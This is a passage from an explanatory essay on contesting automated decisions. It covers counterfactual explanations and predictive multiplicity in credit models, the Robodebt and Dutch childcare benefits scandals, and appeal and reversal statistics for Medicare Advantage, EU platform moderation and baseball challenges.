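If the bank's record is accurate, an error at the third level implies errors at the two below it. An error at the top level doesn't always imply errors at the lower levels, because an applicant with terrible prospects might win the lottery and repay. Refusing her would then have been a mistake, though not unreasonable on any evidence available at the time.

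To see why explanations get stuck near the bottom, take an example the researchers built from a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applications. Their model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more turned a refusal into an approval, which is absurd. (The model was a poor one, chosen for illustration. It was right 68% of the time, when approving everybody would have scored about 70%.)

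A counterfactual explanation can show a refused applicant that the model would approve an almost identical request. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model got one of them wrong, but the mistake may be the approval, so the applicant could still lose an appeal. Suppose a bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 50%, and an applicant's true chance is 20%. The model estimates 40% and correctly refuses. Someone almost identical has a true chance of 26%, but the model estimates 52% and approves the loan. A counterfactual would lead the first applicant to this inconsistency, even though the model's mistake was approving the second loan.

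Other common methods have the same limitation. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case to show which factors push the estimate up or down. For the same German applicant, it found that asking for a larger loan raised the estimated chance of repayment. That suggests the model's estimates are inaccurate for similar applicants, but they can be inaccurate without any decision being wrong. Anchors looks for a short rule that is enough to determine the model's decision, such as a low bank balance combined with a loan of more than 31 months. If some people who fit the rule clearly deserve a loan, the model is making bad decisions, but not necessarily about this applicant.

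All three methods also rely on common sense, which is sometimes wrong. For example, a lender may have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently. Since nearly every model makes some errors, showing that it made one in a similar case doesn't give the bank much reason to change its answer.

### When equally good models disagree

A bank that trains a model makes many choices that have no right answer. Some are matters of convention and some are random, such as the number used to seed training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

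Suppose Marta's bank trains 100 models, varying only these choices, and all of them meet its standard for accuracy. Sixty would refuse her and 40 would approve her. If the correct decision is to approve, 60% of the models are wrong about her, and if it is to refuse, 40% are. So a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, if a share *a* of the models would approve her, the chance of error is at least the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a*.

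This evidence reaches the third level because it concerns Marta's own application and not a neighbour's. The bank also can't easily dismiss the evidence, because it chose its model from many that scored equally well under its own methods. Unless the bank has a reason to prefer that model, it has little reason to insist on the refusal.

The argument has limits. The guaranteed minimum chance of error can never be more than 50%, so disagreement among the models can't show that a refusal was probably wrong. Agreement doesn't show that it was right, either, because 100 models trained on the same biased data may all make the same mistake. The bound also assumes that the bank's record about the applicant is accurate. And the bank would have to train the extra models itself and report honestly how they voted, which is why Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw the models at random before looking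 at her data.

If Marta's refusal really came down to a random number, it seems to pass Pettit's tough-luck test, since it was just bad luck. But a fair lottery would give her a new chance each time she applied. The bank will keep refusing her for as long as it uses this model, and other banks may too if they buy it. When equally good models split 60 to 40 on a case, sending it to a person or drawing lots again would be fairer than letting one arbitrary draw settle every application.

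### Wrong records and missing evidence

Proving that the bank has the wrong data is simpler. If Marta shows that she earns €2,500 and the model approves her at that income, the bank must either approve her or admit that it doesn't trust its model. To find out whether an error changed the result, she needs to see her record and try corrected values in the model.

She might also offer evidence that wasn't among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job starting next month. The researchers defend this on the principle that decisions should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that extra information does not increase an ideal predictor's mistakes, on average. A professor who suspects a student of cheating already follows this principle when he looks at the student's earlier drafts before deciding.

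A bank's model can't process Marta's contract, though, so someone has to judge how much it raises her chance of repaying, and Marta has to persuade them. Her right to express her point of view under Article 22 helps only if the reviewer may consider information the model didn't use. A reviewer who only checks whether the computer followed its rules will find no error.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that the GDPR arguably gives people access to all this evidence already, and that standard explanations alone don't satisfy the right to contest. They may be right about what a challenger needs, but their reading of the law is ambitious. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice seemed willing to accept something close to a counterfactual explanation.

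### Enough for a review, or enough to win?

Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about the usual explanations, but they require less from an explanation. They distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and call a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence for a review. By that standard, the request for 38 more is valuable because it gives a human good reason to look again, even though it doesn't prove that the applicant deserved the loan.

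Counterfactuals are most powerful in cases of discrimination. If a job applicant learns that the same application from a white candidate would have got an interview, that alone may justify a challenge. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, challenged employers that had rejected him because of personality tests. He would have needed to know that better test results would have got him an interview, and to show that the tests were picking up his illness and that it didn't affect his work.

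But every decision has many true counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to send. An employer that screens out older applicants could truthfully tell one of them that a doctorate would have got him an interview. Explanations that help people reapply also tend to concern things they can change, such as savings, while those that expose discrimination often concern things they can't, such as race or age.

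Checking a model for bias requires testing combinations of traits as well as each trait alone, because a model might treat white applicants and men like everyone else but favour white men. The number of checks therefore grows quickly, from three for two suspect traits to 31 for five.

Huang and Grote would therefore let people ask the model several questions of their own. Marta could ask what it would have decided if she were younger, lived in another district or had a steadier income. The company would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers who understand the model and the law and can ask about relevant details they haven't thought to mention.

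Case workers cost money, and giving out more information makes it easier for well-advised applicants to manipulate the system. Some philosophers would rather have independent bodies test models before use, roughly as regulators test medicines. Huang and Grote object that this leaves individuals with no way to act on their own behalf. As with Congress and its agencies, there is a good case for having both testing and individual challenges. Testing could catch a model that misjudges all nurses, which Marta couldn't discover alone, but it wouldn't catch a typing error in her income.

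### Building systems for challenge

Kars Alfrink and colleagues argued in 2022 for contestability by design, in which designers make AI systems open to human intervention throughout their life, including while they are being built. Diakopoulos lists features that might help, such as a review process, documentation, ways to find other people with the same problem, and a role for affected people in the design. Marta's bank could show her its record before deciding, keep the data and model version behind each refusal, and send close cases to a reviewer with the power to approve them.

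These are sensible measures, and some are very hard to add later. If the bank replaces its model every month and doesn't keep the old versions, nobody can reconstruct why it refused Marta in March.

Huang and Grote think the concept of contestability is too broad because it covers two different questions. The first is whether a bank should use a particular model at all. That question concerns everyone the model affects, and the bank and its experts should have to show that the model is reliable. The second is whether the model was wrong about one person, such as Marta, who usually bears the burden of proof. If both count as contestability, a bank might offer an appeals form instead of testing the model properly. Their distinction is helpful, but an applicant who can question only her own result cannot object to a rule that treats everyone badly.

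Others doubt that much of what companies now provide helps people challenge a decision. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, complain that most work on explanations is hard for ordinary people to understand, covers only the inside of the model, and is not connected to any power to change things. An explanation of a refusal is of little use if the person has no one to send it to.

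Abiri has a deeper objection to companies that build their own systems of appeal. He grants that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they don't justify a private company making rules for public speech. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of the company's decisions to remove posts.

The four levels of contestability have a similar limit, which their inventors acknowledge. An applicant can use them to argue that the bank misapplied its own principles, but not that the principles themselves are wrong. If the bank requires a 90% chance of repayment, an applicant with an 85% chance can't use them to argue that it should lend to people like her, because the bank followed its own rule. She may still have good reasons for wanting a lower threshold, for instance that the current one shuts nearly everyone in her district out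 of borrowing. To raise them, she needs a regulator, a legislature or a campaign that can challenge the threshold itself.

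## Why did challenges fail in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 people under a scheme that broke the country's social security law. The Dutch tax authority reclaimed childcare allowances from tens of thousands of families, under a reading of the law that the country's highest administrative court upheld for years. People in both countries could appeal to independent reviewers at little or no charge, and thousands did, but both governments kept issuing demands.

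Both governments used simple automation by today's standards. Australia's system spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to decide which applications to check, but calculating what each family owed required only basic arithmetic.

### An income spread over the whole year

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year. So the system spread that total evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

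Suppose Daniel earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses his job and receives benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting that he is earning nothing. Averaging spreads his income over all 26 fortnights of the year, so he appears to have failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights he was on benefits. Suppose also that his benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar he earns above A$100 (the real rules were more complicated). With an income of A$1,000, he would have been entitled to only A$50. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although he owes nothing.

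Income averaging works for someone who earns the same amount all year, which few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly bad for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he noticed the mistake in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that".

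The Federal Court judge Beach (2026) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the system required a person to account for an apparent overpayment before treating it as a debt. If the person failed to, the government decided that they owed the money and could take it from their later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

Robodebt put the burden of proof on the person least able to meet it. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. In 2016, a former waiter might have needed payslips from a café that had closed four years earlier. The department could legally demand wage records from employers, and before the scheme its staff had often done so, but this took time. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending out more than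 20,000 notices a week, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ.

### The tribunal that nobody listened to

People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was not a lawful way to raise a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled the same way four more times that year. In September he learned by email that his term was ending. Nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason, but a reviewer whose job depends on the government is less secure than the republican standard requires.

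Other tribunal members ruled as Carney did. The newspaper reported 431 tribunal decisions against averaging and 114 that accepted it. Shorten, the minister who later dealt with the aftermath, gave a slightly lower figure of 424 decisions against it in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count, the department lost nearly four cases in five.

Robodebt survived because each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal made these first-tier decisions in private and did not publish them, so a woman in Perth would not have known that a man in Sydney had won with the same argument. The department did not appeal any of them. An appeal could have led to a public ruling by a higher tier or a court on whether averaging was legal.

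The government lost little money by not appealing when people successfully challenged their debts. By Beach's figures, it asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts, or about A$4,100 a person. If the 431 successful challengers had average debts, their wins cost it about A$1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of the total. An appeal would have put the other 99.9% at risk. Whatever the officials' motives, they had a strong financial reason to accept each defeat and continue the scheme.

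Some officials may not have known that they were losing. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read one of the key rulings, or legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) quotes her as saying that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. A count of how often the department lost on averaging would have shown the problem without anyone having to read every decision.

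The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had the power to examine the whole scheme and did so in 2017. He recommended clearer letters and better support but did not settle whether the debts were legal. Years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. He depended on the officials he was investigating to tell him what legal advice they had received.

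### The test case

The scheme ended in the Federal Court. Victoria's state legal aid service first sued on behalf of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, but the government recalculated her debt to zero before the court could rule on averaging, so her case didn't help anyone else.

The service then took up the case of Deanna Amato. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says the government had claimed A$2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and seized her tax refund. She learned of the debt only when the refund didn't arrive. The government reduced her debt too, but her lawyers also claimed interest on the money it had taken, so the court still had something to decide.

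On 27 November 2019, the government accepted court orders that her debt was unlawful. About a week earlier, the minister had announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaging alone, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. The Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, had told it in September that it would probably lose. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, noted that lawyers had three years earlier explained what was wrong with the scheme.

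One woman's case achieved what hundreds of tribunal victories had not. The law was the same and the argument was similar, but her case was public, a judge was about to rule on the principle, and her lawyers wanted a ruling more than a quick settlement.

### Paying for Robodebt

In 2020 the government agreed to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By then it had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 people. It also settled a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, for a further A$112 million.

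Murphy (2021) approved that settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. He found that ministers and senior officials should have seen that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. He also said that the government could have prevented much of the distress by either heeding the tribunal or appealing.

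Then the royal commission obtained documents that the claimants had never seen. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents in all, according to the commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The claimants could now allege that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, and the government agreed to a much larger settlement. In June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement and approved A$475 million in compensation. The claimants' case had been worth far less in 2021 because the government held most of the evidence against itself.

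After A$35 million goes to the company that financed the case, the fund leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each of roughly 125,000 registered claimants, on top of refunds. The payments were due by the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*), and parliament passed a law that September to stop the state from recovering any of the money (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The financing company has appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had collected, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

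Few individuals have faced comparable consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which reported in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Besides Wilson, it named Mark Withnell, who had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials prepared the proposal for cabinet. It cleared the others, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had put the scheme forward and later became prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their admissions during the investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial. In the simple model of deterrence, the penalty *k* for individual officials was close to zero for years, and for most it still is.

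### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare allowance covers much of what working parents spend on a nursery or childminder. The tax authority pays it in advance, and parents have to pay the rest. After the year ends, the authority may ask them to prove what they spent.

Suppose Samira's childcare costs €10,000 a year and she is entitled to 90% of it, so she receives €9,000 and must pay the other €1,000 herself. She can prove that she paid €9,500, but she gave the childminder the last €500 in cash and has no receipt. A proportionate rule would give her 90% of €9,500, which is €8,550, and reclaim €450. The Dutch tax authority instead held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid the full cost were entitled to nothing. It would reclaim all €9,000, which she had already spent on childcare.

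Over three years, the same missing €500 a year would leave her owing €27,000. The standard repayment plan lasted 24 months, so she would have to repay €1,125 a month. The tax authority refused even this plan to parents it judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence. It often based that judgement on little more than the size of the debt, and some families lost their homes.

Officials drew this all-or-nothing rule from two 2005 statutes. One tied the allowance to the costs of childcare, and the other required people to repay any overpayment in full. Neither included a hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions.

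### Who came under suspicion?

Enforcement became harsher after 2013, when television journalists revealed that a gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register briefly and claim allowances. Parliament demanded a crackdown. The tax authority set up teams to look for childcare agencies that helped clients commit fraud, and they often suspected every client of an agency under suspicion. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of a few hundred parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Many of these parents had a migrant background.

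From 2013 the tax authority also used a risk model, trained on past applications, to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had given them high scores, so even an official who wanted to help a parent couldn't have told her why her application was picked.

The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator. The tax authority had also used nationality when it searched for organised fraud, and in 2018 it still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, though it no longer had any reason to keep them. The regulator called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. It imposed another fine of €3.7 million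 in 2022 over a secret list of suspected fraudsters. Because one public body was paying another, the fines had little financial effect on any individual.

The use of nationality also matters for Pettit's tough-luck test. A Dutch-born parent might have put being checked down to bad luck, but a parent who learned that her nationality had raised her score had good reason not to. Both would still have faced the same demand to repay the whole allowance if the check found a gap, such as a missing receipt.

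### Fighting without a file

Parents who objected often didn't know what they had to disprove. The tax authority would write that their documents were incomplete without saying which were missing, then reject whatever they sent. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families from the Eindhoven agency. He found that the authority had stopped their allowances without good enough grounds and left them waiting for decisions far beyond the legal time limits. He recommended an apology and compensation, but the families did not get compensation until the end of 2019.

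The tax authority also withheld documents that it should have given to parents and judges. When it finally released files to some parents in December 2019, it had blacked out many of the pages. Its own lawyer, Sandra Palmen, had told her superiors in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her memo did not become public until late 2020. Like the 2014 legal advice in Australia, it would have been excellent evidence for a challenger, but only the government had it.

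### The court that said yes

Dutch parents could take their cases to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government. For years this court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, holding that the law did not allow partial allowances or reduced repayments, whatever the consequences. Some district judges looked for a milder reading of the law, but usually gave up once the higher court had made its position clear.

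On 23 October 2019, the court reversed its position on both points, although Parliament had not changed the wording of the statutes. It held that a parent who had paid part of her costs could keep the corresponding part of her allowance, and that officials had to consider whether a repayment was out of proportion to the parent's mistake. In 2021, the court published a study of its own conduct, which concluded that it had kept to the strict approach for too long, and its president apologised.

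Good judges might have got this wrong because the law said that people had to repay in full, and the Dutch constitution forbids courts to strike down acts of parliament. The judges also saw each case separately, as a dispute about one parent whose paperwork was incomplete. Bellamy, who wants elected legislatures to have the last word, might see the early rulings as proper respect for parliament.

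But a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials in 2020 found that the courts had for years helped to preserve a harsh practice that the law did not require. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, also blamed ministers, officials and parliament. On this view, the judges deferred to the tax authority's reading of the statute more than to the statute itself, so parents who appealed got a second hearing without an independent opinion.

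### What ended it?

The October 2019 ruling ended the all-or-nothing rule, but it did not start the scandal. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for the Eindhoven families, had pursued their cases for years. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published leaked documents, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions that ministers failed to answer properly. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. In July 2020 a new law added a hardship clause.

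The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021, a month after *Unprecedented Injustice* appeared and two months before a scheduled election. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won it and formed the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state could not be prosecuted for this kind of work.

Compensation has been slow and expensive. Ministers set aside €500 million in March 2020, then promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authority had treated wrongly. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Many of them had lost more than €30,000 and had to make a further claim, which again required evidence. In 2025 the government aimed to finish by the end of 2027, eight years after the court's change of course. Palmen, whose memo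 her superiors had ignored, became the junior minister in charge of compensation in December 2024.

A second parliamentary inquiry examined three decades of Dutch anti-fraud policy. Its February 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, found that parliament, government and courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that this could happen again.

### Where did each challenge break down?

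| Step | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Some letters went to old addresses, so people found out when money disappeared | Parents knew of the demand but often not that they were fraud suspects |
| Reasons | Letters didn't make clear that the debt rested on an average | The authority didn't say which documents were missing or why it had checked |
| Cost | The tribunal was free, but people needed payslips from years before | Court fees were low, but cases took years and many parents needed a lawyer |
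| Independent reviewer | The tribunal usually found for the person | The highest court upheld the strict rule until 2019 |
| Remedy | The tribunal could cancel the debt | Most parents with incomplete proof got nothing |
| Effect on the general rule | None until a test case reached a court | Each ruling for the tax authority strengthened the rule |

The first half of the table looks similar for both countries. People received poor notice and even poorer reasons for the decisions, and had to produce evidence that the government could have found more easily. The main difference is at the fourth step, where Australian reviewers mostly rejected the rule but could not overturn it, while Dutch reviewers could have overturned it but upheld it.

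That reading is broadly right, though it oversimplifies both cases. In Australia, about one in five of the tribunal decisions accepted averaging. Two people with identical earnings could get opposite decisions, and the one who lost might never learn that most people in her position had won. The Ombudsman also had the power to investigate the whole scheme, and his failure had nothing to do with the limits of individual appeals.

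The Dutch courts were only part of the problem. The strict rule did not permit officials to hide documents, ignore deadlines or treat all of an agency's clients as suspects. In 2017 the Ombudsman upheld complaints from 232 families about such conduct, and the tax authority's own lawyer agreed with much of what he said. But as in Australia, success for some did not help others in the same position, and thousands of other Dutch parents got nothing.

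The distinction still matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. If the Australian tribunal had published its decisions, lawyers could have collected them and shown a court or a newspaper that the department was losing four times out of five. The Dutch court already published its rulings, and anyone who read them would have learned that appealing was pointless. More appeals could have helped in Australia, but in the Netherlands before 2019, most would have failed.

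### From one win to a new rule

Most Robodebt appellants had a strong power, since the tribunal could annul their debts, but they could not change the rule for everyone. A decision-maker facing many separate challengers can exploit that limit. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a party that is often in court can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those it expects to win. The individual on the other side usually cares only about her own case, so she accepts the settlement. After many years, the published law will favour the party that chose which cases reached judgment.

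Masterton had every reason to be pleased when the government dropped her A$4,000 debt, and her lawyers couldn't ask her to stay in debt for the sake of strangers. Even if every challenger wins, a right to challenge is a weak control over the rule behind the decisions when the decision-maker can end each case by giving in.

The simplest repair would be Murphy's suggestion that the department must either follow a tribunal decision in all similar cases or appeal so that a court can settle the question. This would have brought averaging before a judge in 2017. But a person who has just won might then have to defend her victory in a higher court, so the state would need to pay her lawyers and leave her debt cancelled whatever the result.

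The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made more modest proposals. It recommended publishing first-tier decisions that involve significant points of law and setting up a system to bring them to senior officials' attention. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures would have removed the excuse that nobody knew, but would not have forced officials who did know to act.

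In its response, the Australian Government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Parliament replaced the tribunal with a new one in 2024. The anti-corruption commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies answer the Ombudsman.

Class actions are another solution to the problem, because the government can't end one by paying off a single person. They also suit cases like Robodebt, in which the same mistake affects everyone. But they usually come late. The Australian one began on 19 November 2019, when the scheme was already collapsing, and it led more to refunds and compensation than to a change of policy. A class action would have been harder for the Dutch parents to bring, because their receipts and childminders all differed, though they could have jointly challenged the all-or-nothing rule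 itself.

Changing a rule also doesn't undo what officials have already done under it, so a challenge that gets the rule changed after ten years can fully protect future parents and still come too late for the people who brought it. When the Dutch court changed course in 2019, most parents had already lost their cases or missed the deadline to appeal, and those decisions remained legally final. These parents needed a separate compensation scheme, which has now lasted longer than Robodebt did.

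### Was automation to blame?

If each government had used clerks instead of computers, the Dutch clerks would still have asked Samira for proof, found €500 missing, and demanded €9,000. The statutes, the tax authority and the court had produced that result without the risk model. Without the model, the clerks might have checked different parents, with fewer foreigners among them. That would have been a real improvement, but the families they checked would have been just as badly off.

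Australian clerks could also have averaged Daniel's income by hand, as officials had done in some cases before 2015, usually after trying to get better evidence. But a clerk would have taken time and might have noticed that Daniel was unemployed for half the year. Removing clerks from the process let the government accuse 20,000 people a week at little cost and leave them to find the mistakes. The promised savings depended on this. Automation therefore did more harm in Australia than in the Netherlands, even though the Australian system was cruder.

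Even so, the computer did what officials had designed it to do. The officials had legal advice against the scheme before it began, and the tribunal told them several hundred times that the debts were wrong. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the royal commission's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Better software might have estimated people's fortnightly pay more accurately, but the law required the government to know what they had actually earned.

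The usual safeguards against automated decisions would have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands. If Daniel's letter had honestly explained "we assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year", he could have seen the error at once. A Dutch parent given a full and accurate explanation of the repayment rule would have learned only that the law, as the courts then read it, was against her.

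A right to human review would have done little for the Dutch parents. Officials had already looked at the applications that the model selected, and judges looked at the cases that parents appealed. The parents needed someone willing to question the rule behind the decisions, and until 2019 they were more likely to find that person at a newspaper or in parliament than in court.

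## How often do people use appeals, and do reviewers correct the errors?

Most people who took a Robodebt demand to the tribunal won, but only a small minority of the 433,000 people in the scheme reached it. Judging how well an appeals system works requires knowing how many decisions went against people, how many of those people appealed and how many of them won. Few systems publish all three figures. Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to about 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, is one that does.

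### Refusals of care

Medicare Advantage insurers require doctors to get permission before providing many expensive services, such as chemotherapy or hospital stays. The health research organisation KFF collects the results of these requests each year. The following numbers are based on the percentages in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

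| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer decided a request | 52.8 million | |
| Insurer refused all or part of it | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Patient or doctor appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of refusals |
| Insurer gave way, fully or partly | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals, or 9.3% of refusals |

Four in five appeals succeed, but they reverse fewer than one in ten refusals because so few people appeal. If people appeal against one in ten of 1,000 wrong decisions and win 80% of those appeals, they correct 80 errors, or 8%. A perfect reviewer would correct only 100, whereas the existing reviewer would correct 160 if twice as many people appealed. At this appeal rate, persuading more people to appeal can correct many more errors than improving the reviewer.

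An 8% chance of reversal is also a weak deterrent. In the simple model of an official tempted to abuse power, the penalty would have to be more than eleven times the gain to deter the abuse, but an insurer that loses an appeal usually only has to pay for the treatment.

Appeal rates vary widely between insurers. Patients and doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals at CVS Health but only 1.6% at Kaiser, which is unusual among insurers in mostly running its own hospitals. The overall share of refusals appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019.

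A new federal rule made insurers publish the share of appeals they lost in 2025, but not how many they received. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts that share at 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47% for Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes. The Medicare Advantage figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it doesn't show a fall from the earlier 80.7%.

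The difference may exist because Medicare Advantage insurers must send any appeal they reject to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. Medicaid plans have no such automatic step. The health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers check their own refusals more carefully. If so, outside review also influences many cases that never reach the independent reviewer.

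### Complaints about social media

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a free right to complain to a platform about its decisions to remove posts, suspend accounts or leave up content they have reported. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had challenged this way. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a later count from the platforms' own filings, finds that they reversed their decisions in 39% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN.

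Most decisions still go unchallenged. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight large platforms logged in the same six months. Maynard's figures for four of the eight, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, add up to about 38 million complaints. That suggests roughly one complaint for every 17 decisions, though the two datasets don't match exactly, and Trujillo and colleagues found faults in both kinds of reporting.

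Very few users take a dispute further, to an independent body, although doing so costs them little or nothing. Maynard counts only about 15,000 such disputes, or one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the busier bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content. In another 7,378 cases the platform never sent the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Counting those cases as wins would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but nobody checked whether the platform was right in them.

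Winning may also achieve nothing, because these rulings don't bind the platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the German dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's view in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of the people who complained about Meta got what they wanted. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission has provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge decisions effectively.

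### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

Even if every appeal ruling were correct, the true error rate among Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Insurers reversed 9.3% of refusals on appeal, another 2.2% survived an appeal, and nobody tested the rest. About four in five appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all refusals because people don't appeal at random. Nor does a successful appeal always mean the insurer made a mistake, since some succeed only because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time.

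A high reversal rate is also compatible with very few errors. TikTok says later checks confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to the trade publication Global Dating Insights, yet it reverses its decision in nearly half the complaints it receives. Suppose it removes 1,000 videos, 24 of them wrongly. If 12 people whose videos were wrongly removed complain, along with 14 whose videos broke the rules, and reviewers judge every complaint correctly, TikTok will reverse 12 of 26 decisions, or 46%. This example doesn't show that TikTok's claim is true, since the company did its own checking and the two figures may cover different decisions.

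Reversals can still reveal a bad system. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that reversals set a minimum for the number of errors, however unrepresentative the people who appeal may be. If a platform promises to get no more than 3% of removals wrong and then reverses 47,000 out of a million, it has conceded an error rate of at least 4.7%. It could still claim to have kept its promise only if more than 36% of those reversals weren't real errors. Because reversals give only a minimum, a low count doesn't show that a platform makes few errors. All three researchers work at Meta, and they define errors by the platform's own rules, so their method can't detect a bad rule that the platform applies consistently.

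Baseball is a rare setting where appeals can be checked against camera measurements. Since 2026, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that players made about four challenges a game and won 53.6% of them, but left many wrong calls unchallenged.

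The umpires' judgements moved closer to the official zone that season than earlier trends would predict. The threat of reversal may have improved their first decisions, but the league also changed its definition of the zone at the same time. After losing a challenge, umpires adjusted their calls near the same edge of the zone, but the effect didn't consistently last into the next game. If insurers and ministries respond similarly, an occasional reversal will do little to improve their later decisions unless someone records what was learned from it.

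### Who appeals?

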